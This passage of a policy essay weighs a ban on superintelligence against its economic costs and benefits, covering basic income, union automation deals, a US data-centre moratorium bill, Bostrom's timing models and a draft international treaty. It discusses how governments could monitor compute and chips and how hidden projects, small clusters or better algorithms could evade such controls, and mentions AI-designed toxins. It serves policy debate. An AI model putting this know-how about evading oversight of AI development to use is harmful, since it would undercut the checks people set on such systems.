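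Cost is a bigger problem while most people still work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost more than $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government now spends. Full automation could make the payments affordable, but many people might lose their jobs well before then.

Alaska comes closest to having a permanent basic income. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund that invests oil money. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path. The dividend did not reduce overall employment, although the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

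The dividend has proved less secure than the fund that pays for it. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but when oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's Supreme Court ruled that politicians could decide each year how much to pay. Alaskans, who pay no state income tax, have kept their dividend for more than forty years because they like it and can vote, but they have still had to fight over its size.

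Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would take half of the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026). If the fund's stock was worth $1 trillion and it paid out 4 per cent a year, each of 340 million Americans would receive about $118 a year. That is too little to replace anyone's wages, but the payment would grow if AI companies came to earn much of the national income.

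The socialist magazine Jacobin has published sharply different views of the plan. *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that elites could keep control of a publicly owned company unless the ownership is democratic, and that the workers whose jobs AI threatens may have the largest stake. The other article rejects the fund and calls AI itself "a weapon of class war from above". It argues that workers can bargain because they know things employers need, that investors pay for AI to get that knowledge more cheaply, and that changing the owner doesn't change this.

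This is a good objection to the claim that only the surrounding arrangements matter. A publicly owned machine that did bookkeeping would threaten bookkeepers' jobs as much as a private one. Ownership still makes some difference, because a public owner could choose to deploy the machine slowly or spend the savings on the people it replaced.

### Limits that unions have won

Unions have sometimes controlled automation without a law. In 1960, dockworkers on the American west coast agreed to let employers bring in new machinery. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for guaranteed pay and early retirement, and promised not to lay off fully registered workers because of the machines. The existing workers did well, but the ports needed far fewer people in later generations.

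Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have been less willing to give up jobs in exchange for money. About 45,000 of them struck for three days in October 2024. Their contract, which runs until 2030, forbids fully automated port equipment and protects jobs when employers introduce partly automated machines. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule barring studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. But the rule does not require studios to commission as many scripts as before.

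These agreements protect work as well as income, so they address the complaint about dignity better than cash payments do. They depend on workers being able to stop something valuable by striking. Dockworkers can still do that at a port with little automation, but a strike by accountants would barely disrupt a company that runs its accounts with System A. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and a contract covers only those who are still employed under it.

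### Why the remedies may fall short

Old harms can be serious and hard to treat. Reformers have been trying for two centuries to change the arrangements that have hurt weavers, factory workers and warehouse staff. A new technology can make an old problem much worse, and limiting the technology may be easier than curing the problem. War is far older than nuclear weapons, but few people think governments should deal only with the causes of war and leave the weapons alone.

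Bernie Sanders, in *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, argues that the owners of AI want to replace workers altogether, not just specific jobs. If they succeeded, more people could need help than any retraining programme has handled. On the highest estimate, Chinese imports displaced roughly 200,000 American workers a year, and many never recovered. The Senate staff's speculative figure of 97 million jobs in ten years would be nearly 50 times that rate, and even a tenth of the figure would be almost five times the rate.

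Narayanan answers that AI will spread gradually enough for people and institutions to adapt. He may be right, and the employment figures for 2026 fit his view so far. But slow change helps only if governments act. A supporter of a ban can fairly point out that handloom weaving also took decades to decline, and Parliament used very little of that time to help the weavers.

Money might never make up for some losses, such as the loss of self-government, but a law could still prevent them. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be "already dystopian", however well aligned the AI was. He wants policy to prevent such uses, which would not require a ban on building the technology.

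The hardest reply to answer is that workers may be unable to get remedies once they lose their leverage. The dockworkers, who could close the ports, got a fund, but little help went to the weavers, who had little political power.

### A halt until the remedies are law

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 as S. 4214, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed remedies that met a list of conditions. The ban would cover data centres already under construction. In *‘Slow this thing down’*, Sanders says the aim is to "slow down the revolution and protect workers" while policymakers catch up. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, appeared with him but would rather "steer" AI than impose a moratorium.

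The halt would cover any site that developed or ran AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts with very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers benefit from the gains of AI, through policies to prevent job displacement and to share the wealth of AI companies;
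- new data centres do not raise household bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and use union labour;
- local communities can approve or reject each data centre.

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. *Section by Section*, Sanders's summary of the bill, gives the same conditions in plainer language.

This approach answers Schneier and Sanders better than a simple ban does, because it would not leave the old arrangements in place. It also addresses the worry about leverage. AI companies normally gain when Congress delays taxing their profits, but under this bill they could not build until Congress acted. That would give them a strong reason to accept a wealth fund, and workers would get it while employers still needed them.

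The bill's condition on jobs calls for "putting policies in place to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence", and whether Congress could ever meet it depends on how strictly one reads it. If it means no displacement at all, it is impossible to meet. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, and nobody can reliably tell which of them would have kept their jobs without AI. The condition would also conflict with the demand to share AI's gains, since much of the expected gain comes from doing the same work with fewer people.

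A looser reading of the condition requires only policies that aim to prevent displacement, such as longer notice periods, retraining at the employer's expense or limits on replacing staff. Congress could pass those within a year. But it could also pass a weak retraining programme, declare the condition met and end the moratorium. The bill sets no employment target and gives no agency the job of checking. One Congress also cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without doing anything for workers.

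Conversely, people who wanted no data centres at all could keep the halt in force by blocking the remedies. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators might be enough to block them. A halt meant to last until Congress had protected workers could then become permanent without workers getting any of those protections.

The halt would also fail to prevent some of what it is meant to stop. Existing data centres could keep running software that replaces people, and a company might train a superintelligence in one. Schneier and Sanders point to small Chinese models that can run on personal computers, which no limit on construction would stop. Meanwhile, the bill would block a new data centre for weather forecasting if it ran AI models at scale, even though it would threaten almost no jobs.

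The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Like the ban on superintelligence, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A new version could make the conditions easier to judge, for example by specifying the wage insurance and the share of AI profits that Congress would have to write into law. AI companies would then know what they had to accept before they could build again.

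## What a ban would cost

A ban on superintelligence would deprive people of any benefits it would have brought. Governments would also need powers to enforce the ban, and it would stop some harmless research. Reducing one of these drawbacks can increase another. A simple limit on computing power is easy to police but also stops harmless projects, while a rule that spares them requires officials to inspect each laboratory's work closely. The fifth premise holds only if the harm the ban would prevent outweighs all these drawbacks combined.

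### Medicine, science and growth

Both sides agree that AI can do a great deal of good. In the introduction to the Statement on Superintelligence, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the organisers write that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". They disagree with their critics about how much superintelligence would add.

Weaker AI has already achieved a lot. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Working out the shape of a single protein could once take a laboratory months or years. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial of a drug, found with the help of AI, for a fatal lung disease. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a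 placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the drug may still fail. General-purpose models have also proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades.

Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could speed up medical research. It might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients who took it lived longer.

The economic gains from superintelligence could be large too. Suppose it raised growth in average income from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent. After a ten-year delay, average income would be less than half what it would have been without the delay. But much of that growth would come from the same automation that put people out of work.

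On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies, objected that it would sacrifice such benefits. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, called the ban "a profound mistake" in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said Congress should strengthen safety work while development continues, and warned that China would not stop.

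Castro gave no figures. He called AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative", but the tangible benefits come from existing AI, and the added benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its harms. His criticism applies better to the bill's temporary pause, which would delay the next generation of ordinary models, than to a permanent ban with a high threshold.

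### Bostrom's argument against waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could find cures for their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

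Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model they have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. He calculates that building superintelligence would therefore raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 per cent. In his more complicated models, it is often better to pause for a few months or years after the technology exists but before its full release.

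In these models, waiting helps only by making a catastrophe less likely. Someone who wants a ban to protect work or dignity needs another reason, such as that life after superintelligence would be worse. Bostrom's formula can take account of this. Let *q*₀ be the quality of a year of life now and *q*₁ the quality of a year afterwards. If there is no risk of extinction, building superintelligence is better than never building it when

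1,400 × *q*₁ > 40 × *q*₀.

A permanent ban would then be better only if a year of life after superintelligence was worth less than a thirty-fifth of a year now. Even a pessimist about unemployment would hardly expect life to become that much worse. But Bostrom also considers a case in which people gain only 20 years of life. In that case, a ban would be better if life became more than a third worse, which is easier to imagine for people whom nobody needed any more.

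This way of counting assumes that enough extra years can make up for anything. A woman might reasonably prefer 40 years as a free citizen to 1,400 comfortable years under a ruler she could never remove. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper to argue for speed even though it had "close to zero relevance for policy". Bostrom replied that it could be part of a more complete moral view.

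### The price of ten years

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. Suppose a ban delays superintelligence by exactly that long. Let *s* be the share of deaths that doctors could prevent with the help of superintelligence, and *t* the share they could prevent with the AI that the ban still allows. If the number of deaths would otherwise stay the same, then

deaths caused by the delay = 620 million × (*s* − *t*).

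| Deaths preventable with superintelligence | Deaths preventable with permitted AI | Deaths caused by a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 310 million |
| 50% | 10% | 248 million |
| 50% | 45% | 31 million |
| 10% | 5% | 31 million |

The result depends mostly on the gap between *s* and *t*. If permitted AI could do nearly everything that superintelligence could, the delay would cause a tenth as many deaths as it would if permitted AI achieved nothing. But even 31 million deaths is more than the First World War caused, and would be a terrible loss to accept to protect jobs.

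The time doctors need to test new treatments does not change the total. If cures took 15 years to reach patients, the ten years of avoidable deaths would come later. The date when superintelligence would have arrived without the ban matters more. If developers needed six more years anyway, a ten-year ban would delay it by only four, and every figure in the last column would fall by 60 per cent.

Preventing a death means postponing it, and five extra years are worth much less than a thousand. In his timing models, Bostrom assumes that the people saved would live for a very long time, and he overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or more than 200 million people, but his own daily figure puts the real number at about 62 million.

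### Whether tools would be enough

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks the gap would be small. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without supervision), their generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and their intelligence (how well they do them). He would forbid systems that combine all three at the level of top human experts or above. This threshold is lower than the Statement's because it also rules out machines that only match the experts.

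Aguirre calls much of what remains "Tool AI". AlphaFold qualifies because it is narrow, though highly capable. A self-driving car would be allowed because it can only drive, even though it is autonomous. An adviser that answers expert questions on any subject would also be allowed if it could not act on its own. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers who could achieve a great deal with better tools. He thinks we might "lose surprisingly little" without superintelligence, but calls the longer wait to cure all diseases "a real cost".

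AlphaFold is clearly a tool because it can do little except predict the structures of molecules. The general-purpose models that produced the recent mathematical proofs are much harder to classify. They can discuss any subject and outperform experts in some, so only limits on their autonomy could keep them clearly within what a ban permits. A customer can easily remove those limits with a short program that feeds a model's answers back to it and lets it use a web browser, so that it acts as an agent instead of only giving advice. Whether a model is legal could therefore depend on how each customer sets it up.

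Aguirre would discourage such combinations through liability law. If a system with all three properties hurt someone, its developer would have to pay damages even if the company had been careful, and its executives might face prosecution. A developer that kept one of the properties weak, or guaranteed control over it, would face milder rules. This would give companies a strong reason to limit autonomy, but doing so would lose them sales, because customers want agents that finish the job.

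A bigger problem for the economic argument is that Aguirre distinguishes tools from superintelligence mainly by whether people can control them. He would let developers combine several tools into a highly general and highly capable system, as long as it stayed under strict human control. An employer could replace staff with such a system just as it could with System A, the cheap remote worker. Aguirre expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if governments adopt his proposal, and thinks a basic income or something similar will probably be necessary.

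People who support a ban on economic grounds therefore face a dilemma, because allowing more capable tools means losing fewer benefits but protecting less human work. They can partly avoid this by favouring tools for work that nobody was paid to do. AlphaFold, for example, could benefit medicine enormously without replacing many people, because no laboratory would ever have had time to study 200 million proteins.

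### Research that the ban would stop

Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, debated the ban with Max Tegmark in late 2025. In the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball imagined an AI system that had solved the unsolved problems of mathematics, greatly sped up several sciences, and become better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be very dangerous, but feared that a ban would cover it.

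The Statement's definition would exclude this system if people remained better at many other tasks, but the "match or exceed" wording in the summary from Sanders and Casar probably would not exclude it. A more precise definition would reduce this loss, but it would also help developers stay just below the threshold.

Rules about dangerous abilities can also restrict useful research. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described using drug-discovery software to look for poisons instead of medicines. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. A law that banned every system able to help design chemical weapons would therefore ban some that are good at designing drugs. Lawmakers could license such software, but officials would then have to decide which laboratories to trust.

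Ball objects most strongly to banning superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. He argues that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If the law forbids this, the evidence that could end the ban will never appear. If it makes an exception for an approved group, that group will have a monopoly, which Ball fears could become a "global governmental cartel". According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, because he thought the organisers had included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

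Tegmark replied in the debate that companies often have to show that something is safe before they build it. He said the builder of a nuclear reactor must first calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. Ball answered that aviation regulators check specific facts, such as what the turbine blades are made of, and that nobody has a comparable list for a machine that can do almost anything. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but thinks developers could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

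Bostrom's models offer Ball some support, because they assume that safety research would go fastest once scientists had the finished system to study. That assumption is Bostrom's judgement, not a finding. Smallpox also provides a precedent for letting a few people study something too dangerous for everyone else. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have international permission to keep the virus, and the World Health Organization must approve their research. But the virus is of little commercial use to them. A laboratory with the world's only superintelligence could become extremely rich and powerful, so the exception would need almost as many safeguards as the ban.

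Laboratory tests could not settle the economic concerns anyway, because they can't predict what employers will do with a model. Ball makes a similar point and concludes that regulators should not try to approve models based on their effects on jobs. He fears that unions and established companies would use such a test to block AI that was good for most people. A supporter of a ban could answer that workers deserve some say, but a board of people whose jobs were at risk from a model would probably reject it even if it cured cancer.

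### The powers that enforcement would need

According to Mowshowitz, Ball also argued that stopping superintelligence would require a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal before working out how to achieve it. He questioned Ball's assumptions about how a ban would work and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

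Alexander's question is fairly easy for someone worried only about jobs, though it may be hard for someone who expects extinction. A world body that nobody could control would be worse than high unemployment, and it would destroy the self-government that a ban was supposed to protect. On economic and human grounds, then, a ban is acceptable only if its enforcers remain accountable.

Tegmark compared the ban to the abolition of child labour, which people rightly demanded without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that laws against child labour are far easier to carry out. British history supports both points. Parliament restricted child labour in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but mill owners widely ignored the rules until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. The details did come later, as Tegmark says they can. But a labour law that missed thousands of children could still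 help the others, while one hidden project could make a ban on superintelligence fail completely.

The enforcers would not necessarily need unchecked power. An agency can have strong powers over a few things and still answer to judges and legislators, as nuclear regulators do. Aguirre argues that governments could limit AI through the handful of companies that make advanced chips, without inspecting anyone's data or models. At first, such a system would hardly affect ordinary people. But he acknowledges that within one country it would look a lot like nationalising computing power.

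The monitoring would probably have to expand over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^21 in ten years, which one of today's best AI chips could do within about a month. To keep the limit working, officials would then have to monitor far more computers, perhaps including some in people's homes.

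Governments could also try to slow down the discovery of better training methods. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, would outlaw research into improved AI algorithms. This would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and it might not work for long. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Algorithms may be even harder to control, because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard, while a better algorithm might need only a computer.

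A ban enforced in this way could take away more personal autonomy than it protected. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring warrants for searches, protecting theoretical research and making the powers expire unless the legislature renewed them. Each safeguard would make the ban easier to evade. Supporters who value liberty should probably accept some evasion, but those who fear that a single superintelligence would permanently end self-government can't safely accept much.

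### Treatments that come too late

Abigail Burroughs, an American student, died of cancer in 2001 at the age of 21 after trying to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. A group named after her argued in court that dying patients had a constitutional right to such drugs. It lost in 2007, but in 2018 Congress gave patients a limited right to ask manufacturers for them.

Drug regulators kept the medicines from Burroughs largely because nobody knew whether they were safe for patients like her. Delaying a cure to protect other people's jobs is harder to justify to a patient. But Burroughs could have taken an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, whereas a superintelligence would affect more people than the patients it might help. A ban would also not take away an existing medicine. Respecting a sick person's dignity may require giving her available treatment,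 but it less clearly requires everyone else to accept any technology that might produce a treatment.

A ban would still harm some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from early superintelligence and the least to lose. Many 80-year-olds wouldn't survive a ten-year wait for a cure, though a healthy 30-year-old probably would. He also warns that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Whenever it was due to be lifted, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting longer. Requiring public support could have the same effect, because the people who most needed the ban to end would always be a minority, and many would die before the next vote.

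They also care about other people. A grandmother might give up a chance of living longer if she thought it would protect her grandchildren's freedom. That would be admirable, but under the ban she would not get to make the choice herself.

### Who should have to prove their case

Ball thinks anyone who proposes a new system of regulation should meet a high standard of evidence. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Tegmark would put the burden of proof on the companies, as drug regulation does. He argues that learning from mistakes works for cars but not for a technology that could cause irreversible harm.

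They partly disagree about how powerful superintelligence would be. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to one of Ball's essays, criticises him for thinking it would be much less powerful than many people fear. If Ball is right, a ban would prevent less harm, but it would also block fewer benefits. He can't easily argue both that superintelligence would produce wonderful cures and that it would be too weak to upend society.

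Aguirre argues that waiting is the safer mistake, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas people who rushed might lose everything. "Almost everyone" is fair for a ten-year delay, because the 620 million people who would die are about 7.5 per cent of the world's population. After 50 years, most of today's middle-aged people would be dead too, and under the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, nobody would ever benefit.

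Death is also irreversible, so the possibility of irreversible harm doesn't automatically favour caution. Suppose superintelligence would have saved all 620 million people and given everyone a very long life. A ten-year delay would still produce about as much total well-being if it made life roughly 8 per cent better for everyone who survived. That improvement could come, for example, from governments using the time to share out ownership of the machines, but the people who died would get none of it.

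Societies sometimes put freedom or dignity ahead of saving lives. More than a dozen Americans die each day while waiting for an organ transplant, yet the law does not let surgeons take organs from the dead without consent. Protecting people from permanent rule by machines or their owners may justify a similar sacrifice. Protecting people's current jobs does not, because a government can replace lost wages but can't bring anyone back to life.

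## Proposals for international control

If a country banned superintelligence to protect jobs, its workers could still lose them to a superintelligence abroad. If British employers bought their bookkeeping from one over the internet, British bookkeepers would lose work and the profits would go to a company that Britain could hardly tax. Britain could forbid its employers to use such services, which would help people with British customers, such as solicitors, but not those who sell their work abroad. A ban on importing goods designed by a superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because customs officers could not tell whether one had designed a car, for example.

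An American ban would achieve more, because the leading developers are American, but its effect might not last long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they thought another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

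### Whether two rivals would hold back

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to build superintelligence, and both governments expect great wealth and power from being the only one to have it. The numbers below are illustrative scores for how much each government likes an outcome, with the American score first.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
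| **United States builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Building superintelligence raises the United States' score from 3 to 4 if China holds back, and from 1 to 2 if China builds too. China faces the same choice, so both build and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back can't solve it, because each side gains a point by breaking the promise. A treaty would need to penalize cheating by more than one point.

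Suppose both governments fear that superintelligence would harm their own societies, perhaps because most of their citizens would lose their livelihoods and bargaining power.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither government wants to build if the other holds back. But a country that holds back alone does worst, since it loses jobs to imports and has no profits from the machines to tax. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. In this case inspections might be enough, because each government only needs confidence that the other will hold back.

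Leaders who were certain that any superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build one, even if their rival did. Economic fears are seldom that extreme, so they give governments a weaker reason to cooperate. The leaders who decide may also escape the harm themselves. A president could gain growth and military power from a machine that puts a clerk out of work, and might act as in the first table even if most voters would prefer the second.

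### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Their paper includes the full text of a treaty that would put the Statement's prohibition into practice. They want the treaty mainly to prevent extinction, but point out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, so people who don't fear extinction might support it too.

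The United States and China would form the treaty's executive council, which could admit other members later. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that ran the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

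The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition, like the test in the British draft bill, does not concern jobs. In practice the definition would matter less than the limits on training, because members would assume that anyone who exceeded those limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence.

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
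|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers must hand over their code and data for review, use approved methods, and get consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the American bill's pause would apply. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. Owners could keep running those models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

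Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, and bring it into a registered site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so it would be impractical to train a forbidden model on a cluster small enough to escape registration.

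Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier because the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the registered sites to confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Inspectors could repeat some of the work to see whether the operator had described it honestly. They could also require slow cables between the chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

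The treaty would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that worried them. Scher and colleagues think the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Research on particular applications, including drug discovery and "industrial automation", would remain legal.

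Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. The council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it, but no country requested one in that treaty's first 25 years. The draft also relies on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and other members would have to offer the whistleblowers asylum.

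A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the dispute continued, the other countries could impose sanctions and finally act to disrupt the forbidden project. Gathering the chips in known places would make them easier to disable. People who expect extinction may think disrupting a project is worth the risk of war, but hardly anyone would accept that risk to protect jobs, so a treaty with only that purpose would have to rely on trade penalties.

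Scher and colleagues also plan for countries that leave the treaty. The council could limit world production of AI chips each year, so that no member could build up a large stock, withdraw and race ahead. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside the treaty, which would discourage countries from leaving.

The ban might last for decades. Before lifting it, Scher and colleagues would want researchers to have a several-year record of solving problems in making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. They add that leaders may want to require progress on unemployment and concentration of power. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign any such agreement, and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building.

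### Why the limits would have to fall

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as training methods improve, the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. To keep the same ability out of reach after *t* years, the cap would have to be

10^24 / 3^*t* operations.

After four years that is 10^24 divided by 81, or about 1.2 × 10^22, close to the level at which the draft's monitoring begins.

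| Years after signing | Cap needed | Time 16 H100s would take to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^20 | Under 3 hours |

The permitted size of an unregistered cluster would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for individual machines.

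This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed the fall in computing needed to a factor of 1.3 a year, the cap after four years would be about 3.5 × 10^23, and 16 chips would still take more than eight months to reach it. But a single discovery could make this estimate wrong. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

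A limit on training also doesn't control what people do with finished models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to do much of the work of creating a superintelligence. That is harder to believe now that models write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Inspectors might therefore have to check what the models were working on, which would be much more intrusive than checking whether a cluster was training a new model.

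### Inspection, joint ownership, deterrence and pacing

Some people would rather license superintelligence than ban it. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, to oversee superintelligence. Such an agency could stop dangerous projects and let safe ones continue. But if its only test was safety, it would have to approve an obedient superintelligence even if it would put everyone out of work.

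Governments could instead build superintelligence together in one shared laboratory, which would remove the race between them. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international authority control of the most dangerous work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Joint owners of a superintelligence could agree from the start to share its income, which might reassure people who worry about who gets the money. The design does not address the objection to machines surpassing people, and whoever ran the laboratory would have enormous power.

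A third approach, which needs no treaty, is deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival dominance. The sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This could preserve the balance of power, but a government content with that balance would have no reason to attack a rival's AI systems just because they were replacing workers.

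Dario Amodei wants to slow development without banning superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. In their response, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which would not help a bookkeeper who needs two years to retrain. Competitors carry on when one company slows down alone, as they do when one country bans superintelligence alone.

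Pacing could do much more if governments made it compulsory for everyone. Spreading ten years of automation over thirty would give schools, unions and tax authorities time to respond. But people who want a ban doubt that anyone would know when to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that developers can't predict when a model will become dangerous, so they could easily go too far. Chips would also spread to more places in the meantime, which would make a later halt harder to verify.

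### Where governments stand

Both bills to ban superintelligence would have their governments seek an international agreement. But neither bill is law, and no country can oblige another to sign one.

The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who had help from ControlAI, urged the government to seek one. He pointed out that states had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He also cited Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days.

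Several peers agreed with him about the danger but not the remedy. The engineer Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump would probably obstruct it. Lord Markham, also a Conservative, argued that rogue states and terrorists could build superintelligence in secret more easily than nuclear weapons, so a one-sided moratorium would only hold back the more responsible side. His claim about secrecy seems exaggerated at present, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and large data centres are hard to hide. It will become more convincing if the computing needed keeps falling.

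Hardly anyone in the debate discussed work. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, warned that a small group could use superintelligence to make most people "obsolete and politically powerless". The Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium until machines could combine intelligence with wisdom and love, and left the subject of employment for another debate. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not commit the government to a moratorium. She defended regulating most AI at the point of use and said Britain had to be competitive to be resilient.

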